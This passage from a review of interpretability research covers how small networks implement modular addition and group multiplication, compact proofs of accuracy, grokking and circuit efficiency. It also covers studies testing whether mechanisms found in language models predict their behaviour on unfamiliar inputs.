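Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that similar networks can add in another way. They called the rotation algorithm the Clock. When they trained a transformer with constant attention, so that it could not use attention to multiply, it learned a different algorithm, which they called the Pizza.

The Pizza also places the numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between *a* and *b*. On a clock face, the midpoint of 2 and 4 lies on the line through 3 and 9, and so does the midpoint of 1 and 5. Both pairs add up to 6. The midpoint of 7 and 11, which also give 6 on a clock, is on the same line, on the other side of the centre. A network can therefore read off the sum from the line nearest to the midpoint, as if it were finding a slice of pizza. The two algorithms give an answer *c* these scores:

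Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor in the Pizza formula is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, which is zero for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the midpoint can't be used to distinguish their sums. Networks make up for this by using several frequencies, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one frequency's circle can be close together on another's.

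Zhong and colleagues tested the account by keeping only one circle at a time in each network's embeddings. In the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula then explained 99 per cent of the variation in the output scores, while the Clock formula explained 75 per cent. This network's accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between *a* and *b*. In the standard transformer, accuracy did not depend on this difference.

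The intact networks answered every pair correctly, so someone can predict their answers just by knowing that they add correctly, without knowing which algorithm they use or even that they use circles. The algorithms explain why the answers are right and lead to different predictions about which answers will go wrong if someone damages the network.

The recovered algorithms also cover only some of the networks that generalise. Zhong and colleagues found clearly circular embeddings in only 34 per cent of their one-layer transformers and in 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. They left the others for later study.

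### One family of algorithms

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clocks and Pizzas are both versions of an approximate Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. A prime *p* has no factors to use in this way. On their account, each neuron instead responds to a range of neighbouring positions on its circle, and the right answer is the number that lies within the ranges picked out at every frequency.

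McCracken and colleagues also prove how many frequencies are enough, assuming that each neuron uses a single frequency and that the frequencies are random. For *p* = 113, six frequencies give at least a 90 per cent chance that the correct answer's score exceeds every other answer's by a tenth of the maximum score. For a *p* ten times as large, eight are enough. In trained networks with many values of *p*, they found that the number of frequencies grew with the logarithm of *p*, as predicted. The shared template is therefore informative, but it leaves out how each network carries out the steps, which is where the Clock and the Pizza differ.

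Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the Clock does not occur in practice. They examined the inputs to the MLP neurons in a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of a Clock. For each frequency, those inputs formed a flat disc, as the Pizza predicts, rather than the circle a Clock should give. Across hundreds of trained networks, nearly the same input pairs also activated neurons most strongly in the standard and constant-attention transformers.

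This is good evidence that both kinds of transformer give their MLP neurons similar information. It is weaker evidence that they run the same algorithm, because Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared activations without intervening on them. The transformers also differ in how much their output scores depend on *a* − *b*. Zhong and colleagues measured this on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher means less dependence, and got 0.85 for the standard transformer and 0.17 for the one with constant attention.

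None of this yet explains how neurons that only add their inputs and apply a simple function can produce the products in step 2. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, answer this for a network with one hidden layer and no attention. Each neuron has one frequency and a phase φ, which is its starting point on the circle. It adds cos(*wa* + φ) and cos(*wb* + φ), applies its function, and multiplies the result by cos(*wc* + 2φ) to give a score for *c*. A single neuron gives a noisy score, but the neurons at each frequency have evenly spread phases, so most of the noise cancels. If the function is squaring, which makes the mathematics simpler, the average over all phases is

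½cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) + ¼cos(*w*(2*a* − *c*)) + ¼cos(*w*(2*b* − *c*))

The first term is highest for the right answer, and the other two are highest for 2*a* and 2*b*. In the example with *p* = 7, summing over all three frequencies gives the right answer, 1, a score of 1.25. The answers 6 and 3, which are the remainders of 2 × 3 and 2 × 5, each score 0.375, and the other four score −0.5. The expression equals cos²(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is the Pizza formula with its extra factor squared.

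### Networks that multiply permutations

The numbers used in modular addition form a group, which is a set with a fixed rule for combining any two elements and an inverse for every element. Another group, *S*₅, contains the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, and two rearrangements are combined by doing one after the other. Researchers have trained small networks to predict the result, and these networks grok too.

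*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the rotation algorithm to such groups. Mathematicians can represent each element of a group by a matrix, so that combining two elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. In its account, the network converts both inputs to matrices, multiplies them, and gives the highest score to the element whose matrix matches the product.

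Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the same experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and reached a different conclusion. They argued that each neuron checks whether the result belongs to a certain set, such as the 24 rearrangements that move the second object to the fourth position. The network can identify a single rearrangement by combining enough of these checks.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both descriptions of the individual neurons were correct, but neither explained how the neurons combine to give the answer. The first description left the matrix multiplication unexplained, and the second allowed many sets of weights that would not work. In the networks that Wu and colleagues could explain, the weights come from a small set of vectors that the group's matrices permute.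 For *S*₅, one such set has five evenly spaced vectors in a four-dimensional space. The network has neurons for every pair of vectors in the set, and this pairing gives the right answer the highest score.

Stander and colleagues supported their account with causal interventions. Wu and colleagues repeated those interventions on a network for which the account could not be true, and the results still favoured it. They concluded that interventions can give strong evidence against an explanation but weaker evidence for one, so they used a more demanding test.

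### Compact proofs

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tests an explanation of a network by using it to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy. Running the network on every input would prove a bound without any explanation, but this takes too long when there are many inputs. A good explanation should allow a shorter proof, because it shows which cases don't need to be checked separately.

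Gross and colleagues trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks do this by attending more to larger numbers and copying whatever they attend to. On average, each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, so 13 gets about 76 per cent of the attention in the input (10, 12, 13, 7).

The network has 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs. Gross and colleagues used its structure to prove that if it is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it is also right on many others. A proof based on this needs to check only about 64³ cases, so they call it cubic. Their "sub-cubic" proofs use more of the explanation, including the finding that attention depends mainly on the size of the number receiving it. Where the explanation doesn't determine what the network does, the proof uses the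 worst case.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |

The last column shows how many numbers one would still need to describe the network's behaviour if the explanation were correct. Proofs that use more of the explanation leave fewer such numbers and are shorter, but they guarantee less because the explanation is only approximately true. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was higher for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents the method as a way to assess an explanation's accuracy and simplicity.

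A compact proof covers every input in a stated set, so unlike a test on a sample, it cannot miss an exception like the one in the earlier network B. It guarantees nothing about inputs outside that set, so a proof for lists of four numbers does not cover lists of five. It also needs an exact definition of the right answer, which is easy to give for the largest of four numbers but not for most of what language models do.

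Wu and colleagues used compact proofs to compare the explanations of networks trained on *S*₅. They built an idealised network from their own explanation and worked out how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealised network's. For example, if the right answer leads by 5 in the idealised network and the differences can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must also give the right answer.

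Wu and colleagues tried this on 100 networks. For about half, the proof guaranteed nearly 100 per cent accuracy, and for the rest it guaranteed nothing. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds to check every input. Proofs based on Stander and colleagues' explanation guaranteed nothing for any of the 100 networks. Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks on which their own proof failed did not fit their explanation. Some, for instance, lacked neurons for certain pairs of vectors. All 100 networks had the properties that the earlier accounts described, so without the proofs the researchers might have believed that they understood all of them.

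A proof can fail even when the explanation is correct, because the researcher's worst-case assumptions may have been too pessimistic. This problem grows with the size of the network. Gross and colleagues found that small errors in several matrices were harmless in practice, but nobody could explain why the errors did not accumulate. The proof therefore had to assume that they did accumulate, which made its guarantee worthless. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main obstacle to using compact proofs on larger models is that people still have to write them by hand.

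### Why comparison generalises and composition does not

In the experiments on arithmetic and permutations, the test inputs were new combinations from the same distribution as the training data. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to answer questions by combining facts stored in their weights, and also tested them out of distribution. One task was composition, where the answer to one question is needed for the next. For example, a model that has learned that Ada's mother is Beth and that Beth works at a bank must say where Ada's mother works. The other task was comparison, such as saying whether Ada is older than Beth.

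The transformers acquired both skills, composition and comparison, only after grokking. They could then answer new questions about facts that they had already combined in other training questions. The out-of-distribution test used facts that they had learned individually but never had to combine during training. On this test, they succeeded at comparison but failed at composition.

The circuits for the two tasks explain the difference. In the composition task, the lower layers look up Ada's mother and the upper layers then look up where she works, so the upper layers need their own copy of the second fact. The model learns to store a copy there only if some training question uses that fact in the second step. The facts in the out-of-distribution test never appear in such questions, so the model has them only in its lower layers and the second lookup fails. In the comparison task, the lower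 layers look up both ages at the same time and the upper layers only compare them, so the model can use any age it has learned.

Unlike the explanations for modular addition, this one accounts for a failure as well as a success. It also implies that sharing weights across all layers would help, because a fact learned once would then be available for both steps. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports that, in earlier research, transformers with shared weights could answer unseen composition questions after long training.

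The same paper also found that grokked transformers with shared weights did not always generalise to new facts as expected, even when they had the circuit. On in-distribution questions, a transformer that had not grokked followed the same path as one that had. The paper concludes that grokking connects memorised facts to an existing reasoning structure, and that grokking and circuit formation can each occur without the other. To predict whether a model can answer a question about a new fact, one therefore has to know both which circuit it has and where it stores that fact.

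### Why training favours one algorithm

A recovered algorithm does not explain why training produced it rather than memorised answers, which would fit the training data just as well. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes that mechanistic interpretability has mostly described what networks learn, and that explaining how and why the mechanisms form remains an opportunity for further research.

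Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) proposed one answer in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. They call a circuit efficient if it produces strong outputs from small weights. Memorising requires larger weights with every extra example, but a general algorithm doesn't, so the general algorithm is more efficient when there are enough examples. Researchers usually train these networks with weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights, so training gradually shifts towards the more efficient circuit.

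Suppose, with invented numbers, that memorising needs 0.1 units of weight per example and a general algorithm needs 300 units in total. The general algorithm then needs less weight than memorising once the dataset exceeds a critical size of 3,000 examples. Varma and colleagues derived two new predictions from this reasoning. If a network has grokked on a large dataset and training continues on a small one, it should go back to memorising and lose its test accuracy, which they call ungrokking. If the dataset is near the critical size, test accuracy should improve late and only partly, which they call semi-grokking. They confirmed both predictions in one-layer transformers.

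These predictions concern how a network will generalise after its training data changes, and nobody could have made them from the graph of the rotation algorithm alone. But circuit efficiency doesn't explain which general algorithm a network will learn. For modular addition, Zhong and colleagues found that weakening the attention mechanism or widening the network led networks to learn Pizzas instead of Clocks. According to He and colleagues, the choice of frequencies results from a competition within each neuron. They prove that the winner depends on the random initial weights, which favour a frequency that starts out strong and whose input and output phases are already nearly aligned. For groups, Wu and colleagues found that networks more often learn the matrices that need fewer neurons. Two representations of *S*₅ both use four-dimensional matrices, but the one that networks learn more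 often needs at least 25 neurons, while the other needs at least 100.

Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, studied networks trained on *S*₅ and other groups. Before training, they calculated from the multiplication table of *S*₅ alone that the embeddings should move towards one of two equally good 16-dimensional subspaces of the 120-dimensional input space. In all twenty training runs, the embeddings moved mainly towards the same one, which the circuit of Stander and colleagues also uses. By the end of training, a median of 90 per cent of the embedding was in that subspace, compared with 13 per cent at the start.

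The researchers then intervened on training. Normal networks took a median of 64,050 steps to generalise, but networks confined to the predicted subspace took 150, while those confined to a random subspace of the same size never generalised. When the researchers paused normal training early and rotated the embeddings towards the predicted subspace, the networks generalised 2.4 times sooner. An equally large rotation towards a random subspace made them generalise only 1.1 times sooner.

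Jeong and colleagues also predicted the highest accuracy networks could reach without the information they need. If the embeddings encode only whether a rearrangement is odd or even, a network can only narrow the answer to 60 possibilities, so its accuracy over all pairs can be at most 1/60. They calculated such limits for 163 combinations of groups, tasks and restrictions, and no trained network exceeded the limit for its test data.

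Weight decay seems to affect how quickly a network finds the subspace more than whether it can generalise once there. Without weight decay, networks confined to the subspace generalised after 200 steps, while normal networks had not generalised after 100,000. However, eight of the twenty normal networks generalised fully with only about a third to just over half of their embeddings in the subspace. Nobody knows why training always favoured the same one of the two candidates. The calculation requires a task with the symmetry of a group and inputs that show this symmetry directly. It does not define a subspace for tasks without algebraic structure, such as continuing ordinary text.

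## Do mechanisms found in language models predict their behaviour on unfamiliar inputs?

Researchers could check an algorithm for modular addition on every possible input, but nobody can do that with a language model. A causal graph of a language model is therefore mainly useful if it helps predict what the model will do on untested inputs. Most interpretability experiments instead predict the effects of interventions on familiar inputs. A few groups have now used what they found inside models on one set of inputs to predict behaviour on another.

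### Two ways to predict whether an answer is right

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For each task, they took a high-level model that earlier researchers had tested and used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find where Llama stores that model's key variable on ordinary prompts. Then they changed the prompts and tried to predict which of Llama's answers would be correct. They reasoned that if Llama still computes the key variable on an unusual prompt, it is probably still using the method that worked on ordinary ones.

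Their first method, counterfactual simulation, checks this with interchange interventions. In indirect object identification, the key variable is whether the right name comes first or second. Suppose a new prompt mentions Mary and then John, and Llama answers "Mary". The researchers copy the position variable from this run into runs on other prompts that Llama answers correctly. One of these mentions Anna and then Paul, and its right answer is "Paul". After the swap, Llama should answer "Anna", because the copied value is "first". If nine of ten swaps give the expected name, the new prompt scores 0.9. A high score suggests that Llama's original answer was right.

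The second method, value probing, needs less computation. The researchers train a linear classifier to read the variable's value from the subspace that DAS found. For a new prompt, the score is the highest probability that the classifier assigns to any value. Probabilities of 0.98 for "first" and 0.02 for "second" give a score of 0.98. Probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 give a score of 0.55, which suggests that Llama may not have computed the variable properly.

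Neither method needs examples of wrong answers. Huang and colleagues compared both methods with two existing approaches. One uses the model's confidence score, which is the probability it gives to its own answer. The other trains a probe on the model's activations, usually at the last token of the prompt, to separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Five tasks and ten changes to the prompts

| Task | What Llama has to do | Key variable | Changes to the prompts |
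|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | Give the name that is not repeated | Position of that name | Names of Chinese poets, written in Chinese; a story followed by a question |
| PriceTag | Decide whether a price is within a range | Two variables, one for each end of the range | A different currency symbol; typing errors |
| RAVEL | Name the country a city is in | The country | Field labels in another language; example cities all from one country |
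| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions | Position of the right option | Options labelled "Alfa", "Bravo" and so on; an extra option, "The correct answer is A" |
| UnlearnHP | Obey an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books | Whether to refuse | Longer passages; a reworded prompt |

Huang and colleagues chose prompt changes that kept the task the same but lowered Llama's accuracy. They call the changed prompts out-of-distribution relative to the mechanism they found, not to Llama's training data, which they could not inspect.

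They measured success by AUC-ROC, on test sets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The AUC-ROC is the probability that the method gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

On ordinary prompts, knowing the mechanism helped only sometimes. Counterfactual simulation scored 0.999 on indirect object identification, compared with 0.935 for the best confidence score. But on PriceTag it scored at most 0.907, while a probe at the last token scored 0.955. The differences were larger on the changed prompts, as six of the ten changes show:

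| Change | Llama's accuracy | Best confidence score | Probe at last token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, currency | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Indirect object, Chinese names | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| RAVEL, language | 90% → 86% | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| MMLU, extra option | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| UnlearnHP, longer passages | 97% → 96% | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |
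| UnlearnHP, reworded | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

The confidence column gives the best of four settings, chosen after the results were known, so it overstates that method's performance. Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes and raised the average AUC-ROC by 13.84 per cent over earlier methods. Value probing was less reliable, scoring 0.870 on PriceTag with typing errors but only 0.611 on indirect object identification with Chinese names.

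In one experiment, Huang and colleagues varied how far the inputs departed from ordinary RAVEL prompts. An ordinary prompt gives one example city and its country before the question, but these prompts gave two examples, both from the same country. Llama's accuracy was 89 per cent with examples from Vietnam and 72 per cent with examples from Suriname. Between these two cases the AUC-ROC of one confidence score fell from 0.903 to 0.693, so the score became less informative as errors became more common. The AUC-ROC of counterfactual simulation stayed above 0.91 for all seven countries tested.

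These comparisons vary both the features a method uses and what it does with them. Huang and colleagues trained two probes that differ only in their features, one using the causal variables and the other using the remaining activations, which they call background variables. The causal probe scored higher on seven of the ten changes, sometimes by a wide margin, such as 0.806 to 0.541 on Chinese names. It scored lower on the reworded prompts for indirect object identification, 0.665 to 0.749, and the scores on the other two changes differed by at most 0.01. So causal features usually carry over better, but some of the advantage of counterfactual simulation comes from the method itself.

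The advantage also depends on how much researchers already know about how the model does the task. MMLU covers 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to international law, and the high-level model describes only how Llama picks an option, not how it works out which one is right. On ordinary MMLU prompts, counterfactual simulation scored 0.785, below the confidence score's 0.810.

Subspaces with a higher interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) generally predicted correctness better, but some subspaces in early layers had a high IIA and were still poor predictors. Huang and colleagues suggest that Llama computes the variables in these early subspaces easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly, in which case checking them would not detect a failure later in the graph.

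### Which wrong answer?

Huang and colleagues predict whether a model's answer is right, but not which wrong answer it will give. If Llama places a city in the wrong country, a low score may indicate the mistake but not which country Llama will name. The method also requires running the model on the new prompt, because the value of the key variable comes from that run. A complete causal graph would give the model's answer, right or wrong, from the prompt alone.

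Even on ordinary prompts, circuits do badly on the stricter test of reproducing the model's errors. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) ran circuits on prompts that the full model gets wrong and counted how often the circuit gave the same wrong answer. The circuits included the published one for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small and others found by three automatic methods. When everything outside the circuit was replaced with average activations, the circuits matched 97.3 to 99.5 per cent of the model's right answers but only 11.4 to 41.7 per cent of its errors. The published circuit recovered 96 per cent of the average logit difference but 15.2 per cent of the errors.

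A circuit that always did the task correctly would match all of GPT-2 small's right answers and none of its errors, so these circuits describe the task more than they describe the model. Average scores don't show this because the model makes few errors.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for what the published circuit was missing. They made 63 additions, each an attention head at a particular token position, chosen to reproduce more of the model's errors. GPT-2 small got 225 of 26,000 new prompts wrong. The expanded circuit reproduced 75.1 per cent of these errors, up from 14.2 per cent, while agreement on right answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. In one case, restoring an omitted head changed what the name movers attended to, and the circuit then gave the model's wrong answer, "Courtney", instead of "Sara".

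Part of the gap arises because errors tend to be close calls, where a small change can alter the answer. When Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers that were equally close, several gaps on school science questions shrank, but those on indirect object identification remained. Some circuits also did much better, including one for completing Python documentation that matched 69 per cent of errors and 66 per cent of right answers. The result still matters for unfamiliar inputs, because models make more errors on them, and the parts that a circuit leaves out may determine those errors.

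A circuit can also be an average over several mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* mixed tasks that a model handles by different mechanisms and found that standard methods could merge these mechanisms into one circuit about as faithful as the separate circuits. Across four tasks and three models, it also found evidence that examples of a single task can rely on different mechanisms. Using a circuit to predict a model's answer to a new prompt would therefore first require knowing which mechanism the prompt will trigger.

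### Predicting a rule from attention patterns

Huang and colleagues argue that only features a model uses can reliably predict its behaviour. But in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) found features that predict behaviour even though causal tests suggest they play a different role, or none.

Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers, with one to three layers, to classify strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. Two rules fit the training data perfectly. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from left to right, the closing parentheses never outnumber the opening ones. Both rules accept "(())" and reject "(()", but only the counting rule accepts "())(", which has two of each kind but closes too early. The training data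 contained only strings on which the rules agree, and strings on which they disagree were kept for the out-of-distribution test.

All the models were at least 99 per cent accurate on held-out strings of the familiar kind. On the new strings, most followed one rule or the other rather than a mixture. A small third group, all with one layer and no weight decay, accepted any string that began with an opening parenthesis. They did not use this shortcut on familiar strings.

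The researchers then looked for a sign of the nesting rule in how the models processed familiar strings. At the end of a string, some attention heads attend differently to positions where closing parentheses outnumber opening ones up to that point. Models with at least one such head usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings. This held for two-layer and three-layer models separately. Predictions based on each model's training settings also improved when the researchers added its attention patterns.

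To test whether the heads help the model apply the nesting rule by detecting early closings, Li and colleagues made every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. They found two types of head. Violation-detecting heads consistently attend to the places where a string has closed too early, and models with these heads became worse at applying the rule, as expected. Sign-matching heads attend to different places depending on how the string ends, and models with these heads became better at applying the rule. Sign-matching heads indicated that a model followed the nesting rule, even though they made it worse at doing so. Disabling heads one at a time gave the same result.

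A second experiment used 79 transformers that turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model can learn to move the first auxiliary verb or the one in the main clause, and the training examples fit both rules. For "The dogs that do wait can bark", moving the first auxiliary gives the ungrammatical "Do the dogs that wait can bark?" Models with an attention head that attended to the main clause's auxiliary on familiar sentences usually moved that auxiliary on new ones. When Li and colleagues disabled these heads, the models' behaviour on new sentences hardly changed.

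These results contradict the general claim that only causal features can predict behaviour. The question-forming models are a stronger counterexample than the sign-matching heads, which do affect the output, but in the opposite direction. Even in the question-forming models, other heads may have compensated for the disabled ones. Li and colleagues compare predictive features that aren't causal to red hair, which is associated with how people respond to painkillers.

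Huang and colleagues predicted which answers one model would get right, whereas Li and colleagues predicted which of many models would follow a rule. An association across models can arise because the same training conditions produce both the head and the rule, even if the head contributes nothing to following the rule. To establish such an association, researchers need many comparable models whose behaviour on the new inputs they already know, and nobody has hundreds of versions of a leading language model. Li and colleagues present their work as a proof of concept and say that random variation between models, which their method relies on, matters less at larger scale.

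Their prediction is in one respect closer to the goal of explaining generalisation, because they made it without running a model on the new inputs. However, they did not derive it from a causal graph. Huang and colleagues use causal variables, but they must run the model on the new input before making a prediction. Neither group used a recovered graph to predict what a model would output on an unfamiliar prompt.

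Li and colleagues also found that testing a graph only on familiar inputs can be misleading. Forcing uniform attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by an average of 0.6 per cent but had large effects on new ones, and the two effects were weakly correlated (0.24). A quarter of the sign-matching heads switched to attending to early closings on the new strings. The researchers suggest that backup circuits compensate for the lost attention patterns on familiar strings but become unreliable on new ones.

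### Many heuristics or one algorithm?

If researchers knew which algorithm a language model uses for arithmetic, they could predict more than whether its answers are right. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) gave an influential answer, that there is no single algorithm. They studied four models on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama3-8B, they found a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.96, in which a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, and MLPs in the middle and late layers produce the answer. High faithfulness required only about 200 neurons, or 1.5 per cent, in each of these layers.

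One important neuron was active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Nikankin and colleagues classified 91 per cent of the most important neurons as heuristics of this kind, each responding to a simple pattern. They called the mechanism a "bag of heuristics" and contrasted it with both a general algorithm and memorised answers.

Rough rules can combine to give an exact answer. In a simplified example, a model is given 226 − 68. One neuron raises the scores of all numbers from 150 to 180, another raises those of numbers ending in 8, and a third raises those of numbers from 140 to 160. Only 158 gets all three increases, so it gets the highest score, although no neuron has computed the subtraction.

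In May 2026, *Arithmetic in the Wild* described a more orderly mechanism, which Llama-3.1-8B uses to answer prompts such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It does the same with weekdays and hours, using the neurons it uses for ordinary sums. Because the model represents months on a circle, it was reasonable to guess from the small networks for modular addition that it would instead rotate around a circle with twelve positions.

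The researchers tested this by copying activations between tasks. When they copied the layer 18 result of "6+8=" into an unrelated question about months, Llama tended to answer "February". When they copied activations from a question about months into an ordinary sum, Llama gave the expected number in over 60 per cent of cases, including answers that were exactly 100 too high. For questions that Llama had answered wrongly, such as "twenty months after October", copying the activations still produced the right sum (30 in this example) in 63 per cent of cases. Llama had often done the addition correctly and then failed to convert the sum to a month.

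The mechanism is also consistent with the pattern of Llama's mistakes. On questions covering no more than one full cycle, Llama's accuracy was 82 per cent for months, 92 per cent for weekdays and 97 per cent for hours. Most errors occurred when the answer passed the end of the cycle, as in "two months after December", which requires the extra conversion. The paper reports this pattern as an observation, not as a prediction.

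In layer 18, 28 MLP neurons account for most of that layer's contribution to addition. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while setting all the layer's other MLP neurons to zero reduced it only to 86 per cent. The 28 neurons form groups that respond to the sum with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. A neuron with period 10, for example, responds the same way to sums of 4, 14 and 24. Each group determines the remainder when the sum is divided by its period, and together the remainders identify the answer.

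These findings conflict less than their names suggest. A neuron that raises the score of every number ending in 4 is a heuristic on its own, but it can also be part of a systematic method carried out by its whole group. *Arithmetic in the Wild* cites Nikankin and colleagues as earlier work on such neurons. On this reading, the 2024 paper described individual neurons and the 2026 paper found how some of them work together. The periods could also explain why earlier researchers had trouble finding a variable for carrying the one in this model, since a group with period 100 can get 91 from 27 and 64 without a separate carry.

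The match is not exact, though. Nikankin and colleagues studied all four operations and a different version of Llama, while the 2026 paper covers only addition and mostly one layer. The 2026 paper probably misses neurons with long periods, because most of the drop to 86 per cent came from sums of two large numbers. The two descriptions also lead to different predictions about unfamiliar numbers. A systematic method should keep working if its parts receive the right inputs, whereas separate heuristics should fail wherever the model never learned a suitable one. To decide between them, researchers would have to predict errors on new kinds of sum before running the model. The 2026 paper tested sums of numbers up to 100, and did not test questions that count backwards, such as the month four months before July.

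### Changing how a classifier generalises

Researchers can also test their understanding of a mechanism by editing it and checking whether the model's behaviour on new inputs changes as intended. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built causal graphs from the latents of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead of attention heads or neurons. They used gradient approximations to estimate the effects of latents and the connections between them, and kept those with the largest effects. They also added nodes for the SAEs' reconstruction errors, so that the graphs would not hide what the SAEs missed. On subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half.

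Marks and colleagues used these graphs in a method called SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). They tested it on a classifier that reads short biographies and decides whether each person is a professor or a nurse. In the training data, gender predicted profession perfectly, so the classifier could learn to rely on either. The researchers found the latents that influenced its decisions, and a person judged from each latent's label whether it was relevant to profession. The researchers set the irrelevant latents to zero, then tested the classifier on balanced data with men and women in both professions.

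| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender | Accuracy on worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The second column of figures shows how often the classifier's output matched the person's gender, so 50 per cent is ideal. The last column shows accuracy on the combination of gender and profession where the classifier did worst. SHIFT nearly removed the classifier's dependence on gender. With retraining, the classifier did about as well as one trained on balanced data, even though whoever chose the latents did not need balanced data.

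This is good evidence that the labels on the latents meant roughly the same thing on the new biographies as on the old ones. If a latent labelled "female pronouns" had really tracked nursing, removing it would have made the classifier worse. But the person judged the latents one at a time, so the result depended little on the arrows between them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) suggests also testing whether a graph predicts the effects of interventions better than descriptions of the latents alone do.

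Later work has mostly improved the score on the same task. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) replaced the general SAEs with ones specialised for a narrow subject, and accuracy on the worst group rose from 76.0 to 88.5 per cent without retraining. A method in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) used fewer latents than SHIFT and ran much faster. Marks and colleagues intended SHIFT to work even when nobody knows in advance what the unwanted signal is. In these experiments, though, the researchers had built the signal into the data themselves, and gender is easy to recognise in a list of labels, so a subtler signal without an obvious name would be a harder test.

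### Predictions fixed in advance

In most of these experiments, researchers could adjust their explanations after seeing the results. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that interpretability should make falsifiable, reproducible and predictive claims, and use them to anticipate failures before anyone observes them. They judged that none of the four families of methods they rated (sparse autoencoders, concept bottleneck models, attention maps and probes) met all three standards.

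Researchers rarely write down numerical predictions before running their experiments. One exception is *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), a study of function vectors, which are activation vectors that can make a model perform a task such as giving the opposite of a word. Before running any model, the researchers predicted a range for the average score across six models on each of twelve tasks. They counted six predictions as falsified and six as partly confirmed, though all twelve results were above the predicted range. For past tenses, they predicted 0.35 to 0.55 and the result was 0.914. They expected capitalising words to fail almost completely, but the result was 0.473. These predictions were about whole tasks rather than particular new inputs, but they suggest how poor researchers' intuitions can be when they cannot revise them after seeing the results.

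A larger test is under way. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest built on the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), a competition for AI systems that solve olympiad-level problems. Entrants receive a problem, a model that solves it, and a type of change to the problem. They must predict whether the model will still succeed after such a change. The organisers write each solution as a short program, so they can vary the problem and recompute the answer. In one geometry problem, for example, they can change the lengths of a triangle's sides. If the model fails on most of the variants, the correct prediction is "not robust".

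The organisers planned to use 150 problems for training and 30 unpublished ones for the final test. Using at least eight models gives about 240 test cases. Entrants submit programs that run on the organisers' computers without internet access, so entrants cannot adjust their predictions after seeing the test cases.

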